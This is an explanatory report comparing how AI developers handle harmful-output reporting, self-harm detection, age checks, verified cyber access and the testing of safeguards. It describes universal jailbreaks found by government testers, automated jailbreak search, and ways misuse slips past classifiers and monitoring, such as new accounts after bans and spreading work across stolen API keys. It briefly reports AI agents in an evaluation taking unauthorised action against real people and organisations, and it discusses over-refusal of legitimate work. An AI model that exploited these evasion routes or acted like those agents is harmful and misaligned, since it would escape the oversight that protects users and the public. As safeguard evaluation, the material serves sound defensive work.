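The quickest way to report a bad answer from Claude is the thumbs-down button on the response. The help centre has more specialised routes, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* page lists 18 articles. A user who has found a way to read strangers' chats presumably needs the article on public vulnerability reporting, while a user who has found a jailbreak needs the article on the model safety bug bounty. Newcomers may not know the difference. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, directs people to the article on reporting harmful responses and safety features that don't work.

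Some people report concerns about someone else, such as a woman who sees worrying messages on her brother's screen. Anthropic has an internal procedure for such warnings from users and third parties, which includes assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is.

The table shows whether users can find a way to get help, reach a person and learn how long an answer will take. It draws on help pages, including Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

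| Problem | Route | Who deals with it | Published waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer from Claude | Thumbs-down button, or email to the user safety team | Not stated | None |
| Suicidal thoughts while using Claude | Banner with helplines | Trained helpline staff outside Anthropic | None; most helplines are open day and night, sometimes with a queue |
| Adult placed in the teen version of ChatGPT | Age check in the account settings | Persona, an outside company | "A short time" once the check succeeds |
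| Failed identity check for Claude | Another attempt, then a help form | Anthropic | None |
| Approved security work blocked by Claude | False-positive form | Anthropic's safeguards team | None |
| Approved security work blocked by OpenAI | OpenAI Support | Support staff | None |
| Application for verified access to Claude | Verification portal | Anthropic | Two days or two weeks for the main tiers |

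Anthropic publishes target times for professionals who want extra access, but none for members of the public who report dangerous answers. In its general safety article, it invites feedback by email but does not promise a reply.

### How products respond to signs of self-harm

Suppose a man tells Claude that his family would be better off without him. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags his message, a banner offers him a chat with a trained person, a phone number or other resources for his country. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies these resources. He would see the 988 Lifeline in the US or the Samaritans in the UK.

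Claude also writes its own reply. Anthropic influences that reply through the system prompt and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point him towards a helpline, a professional, or a friend or relative.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes another option, a safety plan from the non-profit Koko. In about five minutes, the man can write down his warning signs, what helps him cope, whom he can call and how to make his surroundings safer. Koko advises making the plan in a calmer moment, so it doesn't replace a helpline. Anthropic doesn't send his conversation to Koko or the helpline, which protects his privacy but means he has to explain his situation again.

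The banner can appear when nobody is in danger. Anthropic would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it, and users can dismiss the banner. The app waits about two hours before showing it again. If the man dismisses the banner and gets worse during that time, he depends on Claude's own reply. Anthropic describes the banner as a feature of its own app, so people using a deployer's product may not see it.

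OpenAI also changes which model answers. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent the parts of conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, so that help came sooner. A reasoning model may judge the context better, but a person in crisis may not wait for its slower reply. ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, so the routing may have changed.

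### How well the replies work

In late 2025, Anthropic tested its models without the Claude.ai system prompt to see how they behaved on their own. One test used single, synthetic messages, such as a person in crisis asking about methods of self-harm. Another used longer conversations and checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the hardest test, Claude had to continue real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and that older models had sometimes handled badly. Changing course in these conversations is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier answers that appear to be its own.

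| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models differ much less on the single-message test than in longer conversations. Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages but failed in 44% of the longer conversations, which are closer to how a troubled person uses a chatbot. Even Opus 4.5 failed in about one in seven. Not all of these failures were dangerous, because refusing too much also counted as a failure. The scores cover only the models' replies, so they don't measure how often the classifier behind the banner misses someone.

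Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can be harmful when someone is losing touch with reality and wants the chatbot to agree. The test had Claude continue older conversations in which a model might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic did not select them for bad answers. The company attributes the gap between the models partly to training Haiku to push back more, which some users may find excessive.

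In an outside assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered testers crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. The organization still advises teenagers against using Claude for emotional support, arguing that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to a person.

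### Lawsuits and separate rules for teenagers

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that at least a dozen lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. The alleged victims in these cases are users, whereas the Tumbler Ridge suits concern people whom a user attacked. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* mentions a wrongful-death suit over a teenage boy's suicide and reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how OpenAI's chatbots may harm children and teenagers.

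OpenAI responded by announcing parental controls in August 2025 and launching them the next month. In October it appointed eight experts to advise on users' mental health. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company's chief executive wrote in September that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom (Altman, 2025). Under the new rules, ChatGPT could help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but would not discuss suicide with a teenager even for a story.

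Such rules only work if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. On August 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with more protections. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18.

### Errors in estimating age

OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the birth date the user gave, and it can change later. An adult mistaken for a minor keeps the account but loses some features, including sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, until Persona, an identity-verification company, confirms their age.

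According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, because Claude is only for adults. The owner can get the account back by proving their age through Yoti, another outside company. A mistaken estimate is therefore worse for a Claude user than for a ChatGPT user, so Anthropic has reason to wait for stronger evidence before acting.

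ChatGPT's age-detection software has mistaken adults for teenagers and missed apparent teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the software had put some adults in teen mode, and that they worried about how correcting the mistake would affect their privacy. Fowler describes tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, in which testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework over a week. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version.

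The test may have been somewhat unfair, because adult testers may use ChatGPT at different times from real teenagers. But that can't explain why OpenAI's software still treated the accounts as adult after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT referred to their age in its answers. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

### What parents control and when they get an alert

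A parent can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission. The parent can then turn off memory or chat history and set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, but shares only what the parent needs to protect the teenager. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that the company would contact the authorities if harm was imminent and it couldn't reach the parents.

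In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, these alerts often failed. A tester posing as a 13-year-old on a newly linked account said she had cut herself and wanted to cut deeper, and the conversation continued for 15 minutes. Another tester wrote about planning to end her life. Neither conversation produced an alert, and on new accounts even an hour of such talk produced none. The researchers received four alerts, all on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

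OpenAI disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This explains some of the failures, but the testers also saw failures well after that period. The delay is also a problem because a parent may link the accounts in response to something that worried them that day.

The launch of the teen version had mixed effects on ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But for prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for crisis resources, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific kind of health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The fall in hotline mentions could easily be chance if it is based on 100 prompts before and after the launch, but almost certainly not if it is based on 1,000.

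Errors in age estimation can also undo parental controls. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that parents can't verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf. If OpenAI wrongly moves a 15-year-old to an adult account, the parent has to persuade him to correct the error, and he may prefer the adult version. After he corrects it, they may also need to link their accounts again.

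### The privacy cost of proving age or identity

To prove their age to OpenAI, users may have to give Persona a live selfie, a photo of a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate. Yoti lets Claude users choose a selfie, a document or an existing digital ID. It deletes the material as soon as it has checked the person's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the person passed.

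Anthropic uses a separate process when it needs to verify someone's identity. Persona collects a physical identity document and possibly a selfie, and Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can view the records through Persona, for example to review an appeal. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that Anthropic introduced these checks for only a "small number of cases".

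Age prediction affects the privacy even of people who never show a document, because the software analyses their behaviour. ChatGPT users who object can, where the option is available, stop the predictions by verifying their age with Persona, but they must then show Persona their face or a document. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticises OpenAI for describing the Persona check without plain labels such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". Altman called asking adults for ID a "privacy compromise", but thought it worthwhile.

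### Verified access for security professionals

Identity checks also let security professionals past some of the safeguards. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides applicants in a similar way.

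| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Organisations only; up to 75 users | Organisations, and adults on eligible paid plans | Business and enterprise organisations |
| Proof required | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure log-in | Also evidence of expertise, background checks and company-controlled devices | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Separate approval with stronger verification |
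| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Fewer refusals on more models, and a specialised cyber model |
| What stays off limits | Offensive testing; extortion; mass destruction of data | Extortion; mass destruction of data; denial-of-service attacks | Offensive testing; systems the user has no permission to test | Systems the user has no permission to test |

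Anthropic has a further tier, Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation who test systems such as power grids or those that handle transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need only the defensive tier.

Anthropic gives individuals access to stronger models than OpenAI does. At first it reserved Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, but by December an independent researcher with a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes later Mythos models. The same researcher could get OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would keep their standard safeguards. The Red tier reduces refusals on both Astra models and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval.

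Both companies also require tighter security from verified users, because a thief who took over such an account would face fewer restrictions too. Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use only API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it allows no API keys at all. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates misused a stolen key for three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have shortened considerably. Anthropic requires programme members to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention in Daybreak, and customers who have zero data retention need Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

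Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default, so a penetration-testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the programme for a client. In a managed service, the firm's staff may use Claude, but the client may receive only finished work such as a report. OpenAI lets firms test systems with the owners' explicit permission, but firms can't let their clients use Daybreak themselves.

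### Delays and blocks after approval

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. An organisation that applies for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies.

Approval often has no effect until someone turns the access on. At most organisations, an administrator has to assign Anthropic's access to the right group of users. In OpenAI's Codex programming app, the Daybreak switch is off by default, so an approved analyst may still see ordinary refusals. If the settings are right and Claude still blocks permitted work, the analyst can report the block through the false-positive form, which Anthropic (2026) described in an email to a programme member. Anthropic staff review the block and use the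 feedback to improve the safeguards. OpenAI asks for reports to include the exact message, model, time and request ID.

Identity checks can fail legitimate users. A technical fault in OpenAI's verification process led the company to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI apologised, but those users had to apply again under its current rules, with no guarantee of getting access back. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or tell the person which check they failed.

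### Biologists have no equivalent in these schemes

A virologist whose questions trigger a safeguard can't use either programme. Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards and leaves the biology ones in place at every tier, and Daybreak covers only security work. When Claude's biology classifier wrongly flags her question, she can accept an answer from a weaker model or send feedback.

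A similar scheme would be harder to design for biology. A penetration tester can show that a bank has authorised work on particular systems, and the bank can later check what happened. A virologist can prove that she works at a university, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous is useful far beyond her laboratory. Anthropic has banned working scientists, so proof of employment is evidently not enough. A biology scheme would probably need to approve particular projects and rely on an institution's biosafety staff to supervise them.

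### Whether verified access favours large organisations

Large organisations got early access to these schemes. Participants in OpenAI's expanded programme included Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Anthropic first gave its strongest cyber model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026.

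Anthropic's proof requirements are also easier for established companies to meet. For Red Team Access, an in-house team can cite the cybersecurity section of its employer's annual report, an outside audit or a paid bug bounty programme at least a year old. A charity that tests its own website may have none of these.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". Individuals, including bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply for the defensive tier. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue, and a large contract doesn't guarantee a company access to either tier.

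This works well for defensive work but less well for offensive testing. A freelancer who tests the networks of small clinics can't get Red Team Access as an individual. She could register a company, but a small firm normally needs at least two certified testers and a year of trading. It can instead offer other proof, such as recent public credit in the firm's name for finding a software flaw. The rules are cautious because working exploits can do great harm and an employer can supervise its staff. But if the freelancer can't qualify, her clients may get less thorough tests than a bank with its own red team.

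An applicant's location and customers can also count against it. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access must pass a review that the US government takes part in, though Anthropic says it is working with that government to admit more organisations abroad.

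## Testing whether the safeguards work

A freelance security tester who can't get full access to Claude may lose work, and a virologist whose question triggers a classifier gets a weaker answer. Safeguards that burden legitimate users in these ways are justified only if they also stop people who would do harm. To find out whether they do, someone has to attack them deliberately and see how the developer responds.

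### Six measures

The two most familiar measures are the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A developer can improve either one by moving a classifier's threshold, but this worsens the other, so neither means much alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That figure alone doesn't show whether OpenAI is stopping many more attackers or many more administrators whose work resembles an attack.

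A third measure is the computation and delay that a safeguard adds. The fourth is expert effort, usually the hours a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

The last two measures are how long misuse continues before the developer notices, and how long a known weakness goes unrepaired. They can matter as much as expert effort. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer takes four days to notice it and two more to repair it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak 20% of the time. Stronger classifiers that doubled the interval to 60 days would halve that share. Noticing each jailbreak within one day instead of four would also halve it.

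| Measure | Published examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | Anthropic's attack tests; OpenAI's forecasts | The rate in real traffic with every safeguard running |
| Harmless requests blocked | Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic | Rates for the people most affected, such as biologists |
| Added cost and delay | Anthropic's figures on computation | The delay that users notice |
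| Expert effort to defeat a safeguard | AISI's attack times | Repeated tests of named models |
| Time until the developer notices misuse | A few individual cases | Regular figures |
| Time until repair | A few individual cases | Regular figures |

OpenAI's forecasts partly fill the first gap. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. Because the sample comes from ordinary traffic, it includes violations that no safeguard caught at the time. However, it covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecast also describes the model's answers before other safeguards act, and it can't show how a determined attacker would adapt, since the users in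 the sample were replying to an older model.

### From a stated threat to a retest

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers begin a test by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a developer whose policy bans cyber attacks might require its safeguards to prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI also recommends stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.

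The requirement needs a criterion for success that the developer sets before testing, because a developer that sets it after seeing the results can call almost any result a success. For instance, the developer could decide that the safeguards pass if a tester with an ordinary account and 40 hours gets working help on no more than two of ten listed tasks.

The developer then lists its safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that stop someone with access from getting harmful help, such as classifiers, those that keep offenders out entirely, such as bans, and those that keep the other two kinds working over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence, for example by having experts attack the safeguards or by running a fixed set of harmful requests. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or at least assess it.

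The developer also needs a schedule for repeating the tests, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule together justify relying on the safeguards. AISI suggests sharing the reasoning with outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

When an attack succeeds, the developer must repair the weakness and test again. OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and retesting. A retest should include variations on the attack, since a classifier may learn to recognise one wording and still miss another. It should also include harmless requests. Anthropic's June 2026 repair to Fable 5 also flagged routine coding more often, which a retest of the attack alone would not have revealed.

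A well-run test shows how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards, but the developer still has to decide whether that is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, proposes feeding the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards would discourage real misuse. Suppose 200 people a year would seek a model's help with a weapon, and the help would raise each one's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, this would lead to two extra attacks a year. If a jailbreak takes a day of skilled work and only ten people persist, the expected number falls to 0.1. The test measures how long the jailbreak takes, but the developer has to estimate the other numbers from research into attackers and the model's abilities, and the result is only as reliable as those estimates.

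### What government testers found

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found a range of weaknesses both before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak exposed a broader problem, so the company restructured the safeguards. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically.

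Anthropic gave the testers versions of the models with no protection, descriptions of the safeguards and the classifiers' scores, and was in daily contact with them at critical stages. A criminal starting from an ordinary account would have far less help and would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic's account shows that the tests led to improvements, but not how strong the classifiers were afterwards, because it doesn't include the number of weaknesses, the hours the testers spent or the time each repair took.

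CAISI later tested the versions of the Fable 5 safeguards from before and after the June repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether bypassing them would take ten hours of work or a thousand.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of a user's session or impersonate the user, and a trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and classifier training as a result.

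In spring 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

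AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported. Because every round had found a jailbreak, these fixes are weak evidence that another round would have found none.

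Much less is public about tests of Google's safeguards. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no separate report on either company's safeguards. AISI may have included Google's models in tests where it didn't name the models, but a customer can't use those results to compare Gemini with Claude.

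### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the best-defended systems have become much harder to break. AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later model's. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

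| Model | Type of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of AISI's two unnamed models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of AISI's two unnamed models | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | Cyber | Some within hours |

The second and third rows of the table cover different types of misuse, so they don't show that safeguards got weaker. One test also gives only a rough estimate, since the tester may happen to try the right idea early. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes seven hours on average and the time follows an exponential distribution, like the wait for a rare accident. One attempt in 20 would then succeed within about 22 minutes, and one in 20 would take more than 21 hours. A difference between six and seven hours could therefore easily be due to chance. The 40-fold difference between the two models AISI tested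 is much harder to explain by luck. If their safeguards were equally strong, a rise that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who tests safeguards at AISI, says that his team needed about five hours to break one model's protection against biological misuse, but about ten minutes to break its protection against other harmful requests. For the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. A developer that publishes only its biology result can therefore mislead customers about how well it prevents fraud or hacking.

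Customers also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to developers' work on their defences. It has seen much less progress with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply undo its refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers, and the original developer can't repair the copies.

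Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In future, testers might need to report how much computing and how many queries an attack took, as well as human time. The number of queries is particularly useful because a developer is more likely to notice an attack that needs 100,000 queries than one that needs 50.

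### Bug bounties and their limits

A bug bounty can attract hundreds of people with different skills, more than the limited number of testers government institutes employ. The developer pays only for useful findings and can keep the programme open after launch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have said such programmes could help keep safeguards effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

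A bounty in which nobody finds a jailbreak is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems. In the bounty for Anthropic's prototype classifiers, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. That result is compatible with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100 equally skilled people working eight hours a day would, on average, find a jailbreak in little more than a day. The best attackers may also stay away because they dislike the terms or can earn more elsewhere.

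*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticises the terms of jailbreak bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but participants must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to disclose even weaknesses it has already repaired. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn that competitor.

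Confidentiality is useful because criminals could exploit a jailbreak published before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want researchers to be able to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want independent experts to hear appeals about how severe a flaw is, because developers now grade the reports themselves and benefit from rating them minor. Both have their own interests here, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had reports go unanswered. But their proposals would also help anyone trying to check a developer's claims.

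Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, any vulnerability programmes they run exclude jailbreaks. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products. Those buttons work for reporting a single bad answer, but don't let a researcher explain a jailbreak technique. xAI directs researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

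The problem extends beyond the largest companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. The programme doesn't pay, which may limit how much work people put in.

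Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rank such reports. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw before its discovery in 2021 would have been serious, but the same result today would be level 0 because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

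Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the tools. Anthropic drafted the scale after using such a comparison to argue that the Amazon researchers' bypass was minor. A developer can make its failures look less serious by comparing them with a tool that few attackers can use. An outside body could make the comparison more credibly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose such a body, which would also notify every affected developer and publish how long each took to repair its model.

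### Testing the whole programme

Anthropic has said it aims to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very difficult, and to monitor use closely enough to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. The institutes' attack times are evidence of how difficult jailbreaks are, but they don't show how quickly Anthropic's staff would notice someone using one, or whether a ban would keep that person out.

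Earlier cases show that a programme can fail even when its classifiers detect misuse. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, but after it was banned she kept using the service through a second one. Her case would have counted as a success in a test of the classifier alone.

Testing each part separately and combining the results, as AISI's example does, takes less work than testing everything at once, but the results are easy to combine incorrectly. Suppose classifiers miss 10% of harmful projects and account-level monitoring misses 20%. If the two fail independently, only 2% of harmful projects escape both. But if the disguises that get past the classifiers also get past the monitoring, as many as 10% could.

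In a direct test, outside experts would open ordinary accounts and spend days or weeks acting out complete criminal projects against dummy targets. The developer's investigators must not know which accounts belong to testers, or they will look harder than usual. A few managers would need to know, so they could stop a report about a tester from reaching the police.

| Stage | Projects that reach it | Projects that get past it |
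|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals and classifiers | 40 | 18 |
| Account-level monitoring | 18 | 7, which nobody notices |
| Human review | 11 | 3, which reviewers dismiss |
| Ban | 8 | 2, which finish from new accounts |

In total, 12 of the 40 projects succeed. A test of the first stage alone would have shown 18 successes but not the most useful finding, that monitoring missed more than a third of the projects that reached it. With only 40 projects, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, so the developer should be cautious about claiming an improvement if the next test gives 25%. It should also record when each ban came, because a ban on the third day may prevent a data theft that a ban on the twentieth might be too late to stop.

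The same test should include honest people whose work looks suspicious, such as toxicologists and authorised penetration testers. The developer would count how often it blocks their requests or bans them by mistake, and measure how long they wait to get an account back on appeal. Testers could also submit a new jailbreak through the public reporting form and measure how long the developer takes to reply and to fix it. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI was in effect a small test like this.

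Nobody can lawfully upload real child abuse images to test how a developer handles them, so the test has to use harmless files that the developer has added to its hash list. Cyber tests need strict isolation. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

A developer would have to repeat the exercise for each main way of accessing its models. A project that monitoring catches in the Claude app might go undetected if it ran through a cloud host, where another company holds the records, or through 20 stolen API keys whose owners each see a small part of it.

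## How the developers' programmes compare

Customers have to compare safeguards programmes by what is public about them, because no one has published results from running the same end-to-end test on several developers. In the table, D (documented) means the developer or an outside tester has published terms, methods, cases or figures. C (claimed) means the developer describes a practice but gives outsiders little to check it against. U (unpublished) means someone looked for a public programme or contact and found none. A question mark means the answer is unclear, because the developer may do the work without describing it or may describe it somewhere less prominent.

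| Developer | Real-time detection | Account-level monitoring | Retention | Enforcement figures | Advice to deployers | User support | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D: classifiers, with test results | D: methods and cases | D: 30 days for Fable models, with exemptions | D: bans, appeals, NCMEC reports | D | D: appeals, crisis banner | D: government tests; C: strength after repairs |
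| OpenAI | D: image checks, two-stage biology check | D: cases; C: methods | D: six API options | D: NCMEC reports, government requests, EU data | D | D: appeals, age checks, parental alerts | D: government tests; C: strength after repairs |
| Google | D: adjustable filters | D: cases; C: scanning of API projects | ? (separate terms) | ? | D | C: reporting buttons | C: partnership with AISI |
| Microsoft | D: default filters on Azure | D: cases | ? (separate terms) | ? | D | ? | C: partnership with AISI |
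| Amazon | D: filters that customers configure | C: abuse detection on Bedrock | D: varies by model | ? | D | ? | ? |
| Meta | D: a classifier for deployers; ? for its own products | ? | ? | ? | D: licence and API terms | C: email address for reports on Llama | C: bug bounty, scope unclear |
| xAI | C: limits on editing images | ? | ? | ? | D: usage policy | C: email address | D: bounty for ordinary security flaws only |
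| Mistral | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | U: no bug bounty |
| DeepSeek | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | U: no security contact in 2025 | U: no bug bounty |
| Alibaba | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | U: no bug bounty |

A well-documented safeguard can still fail. OpenAI, for example, has explained how it alerts parents to signs of self-harm, but outside testers found that the alerts often didn't arrive. Developers that publish their failures also look better in the table, because a test that found a jailbreak counts as documentation.

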